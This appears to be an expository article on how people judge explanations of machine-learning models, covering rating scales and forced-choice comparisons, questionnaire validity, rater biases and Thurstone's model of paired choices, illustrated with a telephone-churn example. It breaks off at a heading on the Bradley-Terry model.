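# Understandability ratings and forced-choice comparisons in judging explanations of AI models

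## What people are asked when they judge an explanation

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general. An explanation may be a sentence, a picture with the important regions coloured in, or a list of factors with their weights. Programs can generate thousands of these explanations, but to find out whether reading one helps a person understand anything, researchers have to ask people.

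Researchers usually ask people to judge explanations in one of two ways. They show one explanation and have the reader rate it on a scale, say from 1 (strongly disagree that it is clear) to 5 (strongly agree), or they show two and have the reader pick one. They can also test readers by having them use the explanation in a task that has right answers.

### Two explanations of one departing customer

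A telephone company wants to know which customers are about to leave. It has records of past customers, with columns ("features") such as contract type and monthly bill. A model trained on those records predicts "leave" or "stay" for each new customer. The model predicts "leave" for one customer, and somebody wants to know why.

The case comes from Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, who worked with a public set of 7,043 such records. Their model was a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. To explain a prediction they ran SHAP, a method that borrows from game theory to divide the credit for a single prediction among the features. A simple recipe then turned the numbers into prose: state the prediction, list the features that pushed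 towards it in order of weight, and add any that pushed the other way as a caveat. One of the results, in slightly tidier English, comes to this:

> The customer will leave because the contract runs month to month, the internet service is fibre optic, there is no technical support, and the monthly charges of 96.05 are above average. Total charges of 1,740.70, which are below average, count against the prediction.

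Call this the charges explanation. Rossberg and colleagues also trained a second forest on a different set of five features: tenure (how long the customer has been with the company), online backup, online security, technical support and contract. An explanation of the same customer from those features might read:

> The customer will leave because a tenure of 18 months is below average, the contract runs month to month, and there is no online security, technical support or online backup.

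Call this one the tenure explanation. (The wording and the values for security and backup are made up. The 18 months are roughly what 1,740.70 comes to at 96.05 a month.)

These explanations describe two different models, since each forest had only its own five features to work with. The forests perform about equally well, at roughly 75 per cent on a measure that gives leavers and stayers equal weight, but anyone who prefers the charges explanation may partly be preferring the features its model uses. Treating both as explanations of a single model does no harm when laying out the possible questions.

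### The questions

To rate these explanations, a stranger would read the charges explanation alone and mark how far she agrees with some statements about it. Rossberg and colleagues used ten statements, including "The explanation provides useful information" and "The structure of the explanation is not clear". She would then do the same for the tenure explanation, without having to compare the two.

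For a preference choice, she sees both explanations and must say which one she understands better. Neither answer is wrong, even if most people pick the other. Rossberg and colleagues put this question to a separate group of participants.

Ratings and preference choices both measure *reported understanding*, which is what people say they have understood. *Tested understanding* is what people can do with an explanation. In the most common test, a participant reads the explanation, then looks at another customer's record and says whether the model will predict "leave" or "stay". The right answer is the model's output, even when the model is wrong, so "leave" is correct if the model predicts "leave" for a customer who in fact stayed. Researchers call this task *forward simulation*. A model's *simulatability* is how well a person can predict its outputs.

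The test uses another customer because both explanations begin by stating the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases they had just seen explained, so they tested people on different cases. They also balanced the test between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that nobody could score well simply by guessing the true outcome. Most people would guess, without an explanation, that a telephone customer with a monthly contract and a high bill might leave. Hase and Bansal also had people make predictions before and after seeing explanations, and measured the improvement.

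In a fourth question, people see two customers side by side and choose which one the model predicts will leave. All four questions fit in a small table.

| | One explanation at a time | Two options together |
|---|---|---|
| Reported understanding | Rating: "How far do you agree that this explanation is clear?" | Preference choice: "Which of these two explanations do you understand better?" |
| Tested understanding | Prediction: "Here is another customer. Will the model predict 'leave' or 'stay'?" | Test choice: "Here are two other customers. The model predicts that one will leave. Which?" |

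The categories in the bottom row can overlap. When a model has only two possible outputs, the prediction on the left is also a forced choice with a correct answer, so it is a test choice too. It is on the left because the person sees one explanation and one customer.

The rows also differ in what they measure understanding of. "Which do you understand better?" is about the explanations, while forward simulation is about the model. A reader can follow every word of the charges explanation and still not know what the forest would predict for a customer with a two-year contract and an even higher bill. For this reason, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) put understanding of the explanation in its own category in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 user studies. They list 22 studies that measured self-reported understanding of the model and 25 that tested it. Only nine studies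 appear in both lists, so most of this research cannot show whether the people who said they understood the model could also predict its output.

Besides forward simulation, Rong and colleagues describe studies that asked people to name the features a model uses, or to say which way a change in one feature would shift the prediction, such as whether a higher monthly charge would make "leave" more likely. Each of these tests a different part of what understanding might mean, and a person could pass one and fail another.

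### Two meanings of "forced choice"

Much of the vocabulary comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers were judging explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the alternatives into three levels. In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do their real job with the explanations. For example, a telephone company's staff would use them to decide whom to call with an offer. In *human-grounded* evaluation, people, often lay people, do a simplified task. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a measure that a computer can calculate without human participants, such as how few features an explanation cites.

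The ratings and choices described above belong to the middle level, for which Doshi-Velez and Kim gave three example experiments. In *binary forced choice*, people see pairs of explanations and choose the one they think is of higher quality. In *forward simulation*, they get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they get an explanation, an input and an output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, such as whether a two-year contract would turn this customer's "leave" into "stay". None of the three uses ratings, although questionnaires are the usual way to measure reported understanding.

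Later researchers have adapted the two simulation tasks. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) used both on tables of attributes much like the telephone records. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) made the counterfactual task multiple choice, listing possible edits to the input, exactly one of which would change the prediction. Hase and Bansal instead edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's output, because this is easier to do on a large scale than collecting people's own edits.

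Doshi-Velez and Kim described binary forced choice as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". A measure has face validity when it looks right to the people who consider it. By this description, forced choice measures how often an explanation looks good to people, which does not guarantee that they could predict the model's behavior.

In that taxonomy, a forced choice is a preference choice, but elsewhere the term often refers to a task with a correct answer. Psychologists who study perception have long used "two-alternative forced choice" for tasks such as saying which of two lights was brighter, and some AI researchers follow them. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants studied reference images and then said which of two photographs would strongly activate one component of an image-recognition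 network. The paper describes this task as both a two-alternative forced choice and forward simulation.

In *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations*, Hoernle, Gal and colleagues (2019) took the label "Binary Forced Choice" from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had used it for a question about quality, and applied it to a test with a correct answer. Their models divided recordings of a museum's water simulation into periods, and participants had to decide which of two neighbouring periods an image belonged to.

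The same forced-choice percentage means different things for preference choices and test choices. Suppose a study of the telephone explanations reports a result of 65 per cent. If it used preference choices, people picked, for example, the charges explanation 65 per cent of the time and the tenure explanation 35 per cent, and 50 per cent would have meant that neither was ahead. If it used test choices, people were right 65 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. A result of 35 per cent would mean that people preferred the tenure explanation in the preference study, but in the test it would mean that they did worse than guessing, probably because something misled them. A reader who isn't sure which kind of study it was can check whether participants could have given a wrong answer.

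### Clear, faithful and persuasive explanations

All of these questions are about how well people understand, and none directly tests whether the explanation is true. An explanation is *faithful* when it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing this with how convincing people find it. If the forest predicted "leave" almost entirely because of the contract, but the explanation gave the price as the reason, readers would follow the explanation easily and most would find it believable, even though it was false. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't catch this, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

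Making an explanation clearer sometimes makes it less faithful to the model. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Improving Explanations*, an earlier study on the same telephone data. Their models stored the type of contract as separate yes-or-no columns, so the explanations included awkward lines about a contract that was "not One year". Merging the columns into a single plain statement would read better but describe less exactly what the model had used. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, feared the same trade-off across the field. People tend to trust explanations that match what they already expect. If researchers keep copying the methods that people rate highly, their explanations may come to suit the audience better and fit the model less well.

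Tests help with this only up to a point. Someone who can predict the model's outputs has learned something about the model. But customers who have stayed longer have also paid more in total, so an explanation that cited total charges could let people predict fairly well even if the model actually relied on tenure. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which studies the explanations language models give for their own answers, also concedes that an explanation can improve simulatability and still be a persuasive story composed after the fact.

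*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a persuasive explanation as one that convinces people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. A member of the company's staff might read the tenure explanation and agree that this customer will almost certainly leave, yet be unable to predict the model's output for the next customer. She might also understand that the model relies on tenure and still conclude that it is wrong about this customer.

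Rating scales can mix clarity with trust. The last of the ten statements that Rossberg and colleagues used concerns the belief "that the model will return accurate predictions for all reasonable inputs", which is closer to trust than to clarity. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of recommendations, separates the questions. In each trial, participants said whether they would accept the recommendation, answered two comprehension questions that had correct answers, and gave three subjective judgements. The acceptance question came before the comprehension questions so that they could not influence what participants paid attention to when deciding.

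### How the protocol can pick the winner

Researchers mostly run these studies to decide which method of explanation is better, and the answer can depend on how they ask people to judge. Rossberg and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation using both ratings and preference choices. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference, but people clearly favoured the charges explanations when choosing between the two.

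Asking people how well they understand an explanation can give different results from testing their understanding. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on saliency maps (pictures that highlight the parts of an image a model relied on), the ranking of two methods may reverse between subjective evaluation and objective performance. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Kares and colleagues that compared three saliency methods using self-report, tasks with right answers and computed metrics. Which method came out best depended on the kind of evaluation.

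## Ratings: how an answer becomes a score, and what distorts it

People who rate explanations usually answer in a five-point format that the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932. Strictly speaking, a single statement to agree or disagree with, such as "This explanation is clear", is a Likert-type *item*, as *Applying Voting Methods in User Research* (Sageder, Demleitner and colleagues, 2019) points out. A Likert *scale* combines the answers to several items into one score.

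### From statements to a score

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which has become one of the field's standard questionnaires. The first of its eight items is about understanding how the system works. The others cover whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful, and whether it tells the reader how to use the system, how accurate the system is and when to trust it.

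Suppose a reader uses the scale to rate the charges explanation for the departing telephone customer. She followed every word, so she gives the first item a 5. She gives satisfaction and detail a 4 each and completeness a 3. She learns little about how to use the model (2) and finds the explanation moderately useful (3). It contains nothing about accuracy (1) and barely helps her decide when to trust the model (2). Her answers add up to 24 out of a possible 40, an average of 3 per item.

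This reader strongly agreed that she understood, but her average of 3 looks like indifference. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, yet seven of their eight items measure something else. A researcher who cares mainly about clarity should look at the first item separately before relying on the average.

Some questionnaires also contain *reverse-worded* items, where agreement means a worse rating. An early version of this scale had one, which said that the explanation "contains irrelevant details". The researcher subtracts the answer to such an item from 6 before adding it to the rest, so that a 4 becomes a 2. Finally, the researcher averages the totals over all readers and compares the result with the average for the tenure explanation.

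Researchers disagree about how many points a scale should have. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, chose five, citing psychology research that found no real gain in consistency from adding more. The midpoint is more contentious. When Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) submitted *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, which presents a seven-point questionnaire, a reviewer asked what "neutral" could mean for a statement like "I feel confident" and suggested six points instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues replied that some people have no leaning, others have strong feelings in both directions, and people with mixed feelings react badly when they have to take a side. This is a fair defence of the midpoint, but it also makes a middle rating hard to interpret. The rating could come from a reader who found the charges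 explanation moderately clear or from one who found half of it obvious and the other half baffling.

### What the questionnaires ask and who has checked them

Hoffman and colleagues first took their draft items to a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. There, 35 people judged whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Agreement, on an index from −1 to 1, averaged 0.43 among those with doctorates and 0.60 among the computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the critical value but regard the results as reasonably high agreement. They dropped the reverse-worded item because many participants found it confusing.

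They then asked eight volunteers to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a big gap, but with so few people it fell short of the usual standard of significance (p < .08). The reported numbers also contain errors. Eight five-point items can't add up to more than 40, so the total may still have included the ninth item. The reported test statistic, 0.455, doesn't fit the p-value, but 4.55 would, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The bad explanations were also sparse and partly wrong. The scale can probably tell a decent explanation from a very poor one, but this experiment gives little reason to think it could separate two decent ones, like the charges and tenure explanations.

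Later researchers have also changed the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) lists eight items, all about "the trained model". *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) used seven items and describes a five-point scale that runs from 0 to 5, which would be six points. Total scores from such studies aren't comparable.

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) presents the System Causability Scale, which came out of medical AI. Its ten items are modelled on the System Usability Scale, a 1986 questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, which adapted the items, lists statements such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations". Other items cover whether the data included all the relevant causal factors and whether the reader could change the level of detail on demand. A stranger reading the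 charges explanation can't judge either, because she doesn't know why telephone customers leave and the text has no controls. The scale makes more sense for a doctor using an interactive tool.

According to Wijekoon and colleagues, the only validation of this scale is one small pilot study in medicine. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated it and had 15 experts judge the items. Only about half thought it necessary to ask whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, so that item was dropped. The Italian score is the sum of the nine remaining answers divided by 45. Even someone who strongly disagrees with everything scores 0.2, so anyone expecting a scale from 0 to 1 could easily misread the score. Attanasio and Mortezapour left reliability to later studies.

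Vilone and Longo (2023), in *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations*, developed their questionnaire more systematically. They ran a pilot, revised the questionnaire, and then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer alike, to check whether it had the intended structure. They also tested its reliability and compared people's answers with measures computed from the explanations. They concluded that the questionnaire was valid and reliable. The comparison with computed measures is the weakest part of their case, because people's judgements are often only weakly related to such measures (in the largest set of ratings, described below, the two barely correlate). If ratings capture something that computed measures miss, a close match between them doesn't obviously support the questionnaire.

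Another instrument measures how understandable individual features are, before anyone has written an explanation. *The feature understandability scale for human-centred explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces two short questionnaires of eight and nine items, one for numerical features such as the monthly charge and one for categorical features such as the type of contract. A factor analysis supported the structure of both.

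### Single questions on a large scale

Many studies ask a single question about understandability instead of using a questionnaire. The largest example is PASTA, a collection of 633,000 ratings that Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They used 20 methods for explaining image-recognition models to produce about 21,100 explanations. Five people rated each explanation on six questions, including "Is the explanation easy to understand?" The score for each question was the most common of the five answers.

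The raters were 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37. They had training in deep learning and in the methods of explanation, and weekly meetings to clear up confusion. A psychologist helped design the procedure. (The paper says that each person annotated 147 explanations. To reach 633,000 ratings, each would have had to do about 4,400.)

Kazmierczak and colleagues asked raters separately how easy an explanation was to understand and whether it matched how they would have explained the prediction. Ease of understanding averaged 3.46, but the match averaged only 2.83, a difference that a combined score would have hidden. Ratings for ease of understanding were also almost uncorrelated with computed measures of whether the explanation was faithful to the model, with no correlation above 0.08.

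Raters agreed less about ease of understanding than about most of the other questions. In the published version, Kazmierczak and colleagues compare a randomly chosen rater's answer with the most common answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They report 0.73 for ease of understanding and 0.85 for whether the explanation matched the rater's own. Both figures overstate agreement, because the randomly chosen rater's answer was also counted when finding the most common one.

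If a rating relies on a single question, a misreading or a slip directly affects the score, and there are no other answers to check it against. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used a single item after each task to ask participants about their understanding. For this reason, they left those results out of the main text and relied on a 30-item survey instead.

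### Cronbach's alpha

With several items, a researcher can check whether people answer them consistently. The usual statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*. For *k* items whose answers have an average correlation of *r* with each other, and roughly equal spread, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Alpha is 0 if people's answers to the items are unrelated, and 1 if each person answers every item the same way. Researchers commonly want at least 0.7. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for their scale, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found 0.746 for a version of it. Hoffman and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.71 between items, which is inconsistent with their alpha. By this formula, eight items with that correlation would have an alpha of 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.43.

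Alpha rises with the number of items. Thirty items with an average correlation of only 0.17 would reach 0.86, so a long questionnaire can look consistent even if its items have little in common. Alpha can also be high because of people's answering habits. If some people agree with every statement and others are cautious about all of them, the items will correlate even though nobody has said anything informative about the explanation. And because alpha measures agreement between items, it doesn't show whether different people agree with each other.

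### Why the same clarity can get a 3 and a 5

Statisticians have a simple model of how people choose a number. Each reader finds an explanation clear to some degree, which nobody can observe directly. This is the *latent scale*. Every reader also has personal cut-off points, or *thresholds*, which divide the latent scale into regions labelled 1 to 5. The reader marks the region in which her impression falls. In symbols, if explanation *j* has a typical clarity of $\theta_j$, then reader *i* has the impression

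$$y^*_{ij} = \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise: a lapse of attention, a word she happens to know, a bad mood. She answers *k* when $y^*_{ij}$ lies between her thresholds $\tau_{i,k-1}$ and $\tau_{i,k}$. Statisticians call this an *ordered-response model*, or an ordered probit if the noise follows a bell curve.

Say that Ines and Paul both read the charges explanation, and that it strikes both of them as equally clear, at 0.6 on the latent scale. (The zero point and the units are arbitrary. Here one unit is the standard deviation of the noise.)

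| | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Answer at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's thresholds | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Paul's thresholds | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Ines gives a 5 only to exceptional explanations, while Paul gives a 5 to any he can read without trouble. A researcher who sees their ratings of the same explanation would wrongly conclude that Paul found it much clearer.

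Differences in how strictly people rate can change a study's result if different people rate the two explanations. Suppose the tenure explanation is clearer, at 1.2. Ines would give it a 4 and Paul would give the charges explanation a 5, so the less clear explanation would score higher. With hundreds of readers assigned at random, both groups have similar numbers of strict and generous people, so the error shrinks but doesn't disappear. With 20 readers in each group, it can be large.

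The *intraclass correlation* says how much of the variation in ratings comes from stable differences between people. It is the variance between people divided by the total variance:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

If it is 0.4, then 40 per cent of the variation is due to some people habitually giving higher numbers than others. (A researcher can also group the ratings by explanation. Then a high value is good news, because it means that different people give the same explanation similar scores.)

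A high intraclass correlation (ICC) means that extra ratings from the same person add less information than ratings from new people. The standard correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number per person. If 50 people give ten ratings each and the ICC is 0.4, the 500 ratings estimate the overall average about as precisely as single ratings from 109 people. PASTA is an extreme case, because even if its ICC were only 0.05, its 24 raters would show how people in general rate these explanations no more precisely than single ratings from about 480 people. Its ratings are much better suited to comparing methods with each other, since a generous rater is generous to all of them.

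### Is it legitimate to average the answers?

The numbers 1 to 5 put answers in order, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. For Paul and Ines, the steps differ. Many statisticians therefore object to averaging such answers, but nearly everyone who runs these studies does it.

Liddell and Kruschke argued against averaging ratings in *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models* (2018). In three leading psychology journals, they found that every paper that analysed ratings had treated them as ordinary quantities. They showed that this can produce differences that don't exist, miss real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups.

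A simple example reproduces the reversal. Suppose all readers share the thresholds −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Nearly everyone finds the charges explanation fairly clear, with an average of 1.0 on the latent scale and a standard deviation of 0.5. Readers disagree more about the tenure explanation, which has a higher average of 1.2 but a standard deviation of 2. The ordered-response model predicts an average rating of 4.00 for the charges explanation and 3.79 for the tenure explanation, so the explanation that is clearer on average gets the lower score. This happens because readers who find the tenure explanation extremely clear can't rate it above 5, while those who find it unclear can rate it as low as 1.

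Norman took the other side in *Likert Scales, Levels of Measurement and the "Laws" of Statistics* (2010), arguing that decades of work had shown the common tests to be robust, meaning they give roughly the right answer even when the data break their assumptions. He also found that, on data from a real questionnaire, ordinary correlations were almost identical to ones that use only the order of the answers. In his view, single items may be ordinal, but totals over many items behave well enough. Liddell and Kruschke reject this last point, and found that averaging over items did not remove the errors.

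Averaging ratings does little harm when two explanations get a similar spread of answers around the middle of the scale. Sageder and colleagues, for example, had 24 people rate four mouse speeds, then ranked the speeds using the mean, the median and two voting methods. All four methods agreed on the best and worst speeds and differed only on the middle two. Averages can mislead when the spreads differ or the answers bunch at one end, and studies of explanations have both problems. In the experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, the standard deviation was 3.40 for good explanations and 11.46 for bad ones. In the survey by Silva and colleagues, it ranged from 18.3 for two types of explanation to 42.3 for another.

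A researcher can easily check whether this matters for a particular study. They can fit an ordered-response model that allows the spreads to differ, and see whether it puts the two explanations in the same order as the averages. If it doesn't, they shouldn't rely on the averages to choose between the explanations. Publishing how many people gave each answer lets others do the same check.

### Habits and circumstances that distort ratings

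Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Sageder and colleagues cite several studies showing that the agree-or-disagree format encourages this. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has no protection against it. Agreeing with any of its eight items raises the score, so a reader who ticks "strongly agree" throughout gets the maximum score of 40. The System Causability Scale has the same weakness, because agreeing raises the score even on the few items that contain the word "not".

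A result from Silva and colleagues should worry anyone who uses such questionnaires. Their 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a virtual agent, which offered one of seven types of explanation or none. Everyone then filled in the 30-item survey, which is scored from 30 to 210. The group without explanations had nothing to rate, yet it averaged 158, far above the midpoint of 120. Some items were about the agent's reasoning, and people may have answered those sincerely, but others were statements such as "The explanations were useful".

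The classic remedy for raters who tend to agree with every statement is to word half of the items in reverse. Someone who strongly agrees with everything then scores exactly at the midpoint. This prevents her agreement from inflating the score, though the score still doesn't reflect her opinion.

Ten of the 30 items in the survey by Silva and colleagues are reverse-scored, so someone who marked 7 on every item would score 150 instead of 210.

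Reverse wording also causes problems. It confused the people who checked the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and readers who miss a "not" give the opposite of the answer they intended. People may also answer such items differently because of the wording itself. When Angelopoulos and colleagues analysed their robot questionnaire, most of the reverse-worded items clustered together, and a reviewer suspected that the cluster reflected phrasing rather than content. The researchers tested this by fitting a model that sorted the items purely by wording. It fitted badly in all three languages, so they kept the cluster as a real aspect of transparency. A simpler remedy is to replace statements with a question such as "How clear is this explanation?", with answers from "not at all clear" to "extremely clear".

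People also differ in how much of the scale they use. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, had 49 people rate explanations of a model that predicts heart disease. They sorted the participants into three groups by their answers, and two of the groups, 27 people in total, tended towards "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Such people strongly influence an average. If Paul marks only 1s and 5s, a slight preference can move his rating by four points, while the same preference moves a cautious reader's rating by one. Labelling every point on the scale may help, because readers then do less guessing about what a 4 means. With enough ratings from each person, a researcher can also estimate personal thresholds, or rescale each person's answers to the same average and spread.

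Ceiling effects occur when ratings pile up at the top of the scale, leaving no room for a better explanation to score higher. The good explanations in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment were probably close to this point, since their ratings had a high average and a small spread. Ratings that vary little cause similar trouble anywhere on the scale, and the feature ratings that Rossberg and colleagues collected for the telephone data fell in a narrow range. The remedy is to use items that are harder to agree with. Almost anyone can agree that the charges explanation is clear, but fewer will agree that they could repeat the steps the agent took, which is an item in Silva and colleagues' survey. A pilot study will show which items nearly everyone endorses.

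The first explanation people see can become an *anchor*, the standard they judge later ones against. In the heart disease study, everyone saw the SHAP explanation first. It got slightly lower ratings than a plain-language explanation of the same decision tree, but Sivaprasad and colleagues concede that the order may be why, and the study can't separate the effect of order from that of the explanation itself. Showing the explanations in random order would have prevented this problem. A few practice examples of good and bad explanations also give everyone a similar standard before the ratings count.

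Raters' standards can also *drift* as they get tired, bored or more expert. Someone who has read 4,000 explanations may well be harsher, or just faster, than at the start. Weekly meetings like those in PASTA may keep raters consistent, but a better check is to have them rate some explanations again and compare the scores. A fixed order is harmless in some designs. Silva and colleagues gave everyone the same questions in the same order, but each person saw only one type of explanation, so fatigue should have affected all the types about equally.

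Finally, people may overstate their understanding to avoid looking stupid. The statement "I did not need support to understand the explanations" is as much about the reader's ability as about the text, and people often overestimate their own understanding even when they aren't trying to impress anyone. Asking about the explanation or about other readers reduces this pressure somewhat, and anonymity should help too. PASTA asked both kinds of question and got nearly the same scores, 3.46 for whether the explanation was easy to understand and 3.44 for whether a large number of people could understand it.

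### What cancels when each person rates both

If Ines and Paul each rate both explanations, the researcher can subtract one rating from the other for each person, which removes much of the difference in their standards. With the thresholds above, the ordered-response model predicts that Ines would give the charges explanation 3.27 on average and the tenure explanation 3.74. Paul would give them 4.39 and 4.71. Their ratings are about a point apart, but both would rate the tenure explanation higher, Ines by 0.47 and Paul by 0.32. Paul's difference is smaller only because his ratings are closer to the top of the scale.

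| Distortion | Effect on the difference between one person's two ratings |
|---|---|
| Strict or generous standards | Mostly cancels, except near the ends of the scale |
| Agreeing with every statement | Mostly cancels if it raises both totals equally, but leaves less room at the top |
| Favouring or avoiding the ends | Does not cancel: it stretches or shrinks the difference |
| Ceiling | Does not cancel: two 5s give a difference of zero |
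| Anchoring on the first explanation | Does not cancel for one person, but can average out if half the readers start with each explanation |
| Drift | Same as anchoring, and smaller if the two ratings are close together in time |
| Wish to look competent | Cancels only if it raises both ratings equally and neither reaches the top |

When each person can rate only one explanation, a baseline survey can still partly correct for how generously people rate. Silva and colleagues had participants answer five questions without explanations, then fill in the survey once before the main task. They adjusted the final scores for these first ones, so an explanation gained no advantage from being shown to someone who gives everything high scores.

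### Good enough, or merely better

Despite these problems, a rating can show that both explanations are poor. If readers give the charges explanation a 1.8 and the tenure explanation a 2.1, the company should probably use neither. A forced choice would have shown only that readers preferred the tenure explanation. In PASTA, for example, some of the 20 methods did better than others, but the average answer on whether explanations matched the rater's own reasoning was below the midpoint, which forced choices between the methods could not have shown.

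A rating can also show whether an explanation passes a fixed standard, such as an average of at least 4. But a 4 is hard to interpret when one reader gives a 5 to an explanation that another would give a 3. The standard means more if similar readers have also rated something of known quality, such as a deliberately bad explanation or no explanation at all. Silva and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different answer, scored 177 on their survey, significantly more than the 158 for no explanation. They report no such advantage for the other six types, and the table of probabilities averaged 145.

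## Choices: how picks between pairs become a scale

In a preference choice, a reader picks the charges explanation or the tenure explanation without having to decide what merits a rating of 4, and the researcher counts the picks.

Suppose 100 people each make this choice once, and 70 pick the tenure explanation. If readers had no preference overall, each pick would be like a coin toss, and the count would average 50 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. Seventy is four standard deviations above that average, which hardly ever happens by chance. Sixty would be borderline, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 5.7 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

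Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who founded this kind of measurement, stressed in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that such figures are "merely proportions of similar judgments", not of correct ones. A study of two explanations could simply count the picks for each, but to put three or more on one scale, researchers need a model of how people choose.

### Thurstone's model

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) considers qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, which people can rank but no instrument measures. Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two samples on different days may pick differently, so the impression each sample makes must fluctuate.

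This is the latent scale again, without the thresholds. Explanation A has a typical clarity of $\theta_A$, and on a given occasion it gives the reader an impression of $\theta_A + \varepsilon_A$, where $\varepsilon_A$ is noise. The same goes for B. She picks A if her impression of A is higher, which happens when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than the gap $d = \theta_A - \theta_B$. If both noises follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and have nothing to do with each other, their variances add up to 2, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2. Therefore

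$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

In the earlier example, the charges explanation was at 0.6 and the tenure explanation at 1.2. For this gap of 0.6, the formula gives a 66 per cent chance of picking the tenure explanation. That chance is the same for Ines and Paul, even though their ratings of the same explanations differed by about a point, because the formula does not include thresholds.

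Researchers mostly use the formula backwards. If 70 per cent pick A, they look up the point with 70 per cent of the area under the bell curve to its left (0.52) and multiply it by √2 to get a gap of 0.74.

Choices also do better than ratings in the earlier case, where the tenure explanation was clearer on average but got the lower average rating because readers disagreed about it more. With the same numbers, 54 per cent of readers would pick the tenure explanation, which puts the two explanations in the right order. However, a study would need more than a thousand choices to reliably tell 54 per cent from 50.

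### Noise that two explanations share

Thurstone saw two reasons why the noise on one item might depend on the noise on the other. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes the correlation positive. But a very fine sample can also make the one beside it look worse, which makes it negative. With a correlation of $r$, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right)$$

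For the same gap of 0.6, the share rises from 64 per cent when $r$ is −0.5 to 66 per cent when it is 0, 73 per cent when it is 0.5 and 83 per cent when it is 0.8.

So a lopsided result doesn't have to mean a large difference in clarity. If two copies of the charges explanation differ only by one clumsy word, a reader's mood and knowledge of telephone contracts affect both almost equally, so $r$ might be 0.99. With a gap of only 0.1, the better copy would then get 76 per cent of the picks, compared with 53 per cent if the noise were independent. A researcher can't tell from the picks alone whether an improvement is big, or tiny but noticed by everybody.

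Thurstone thought it safe to set $r$ to zero for complicated things like handwriting. The √2 formula also assumes that every item is equally noisy, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling".

### The Bradley-Terry model

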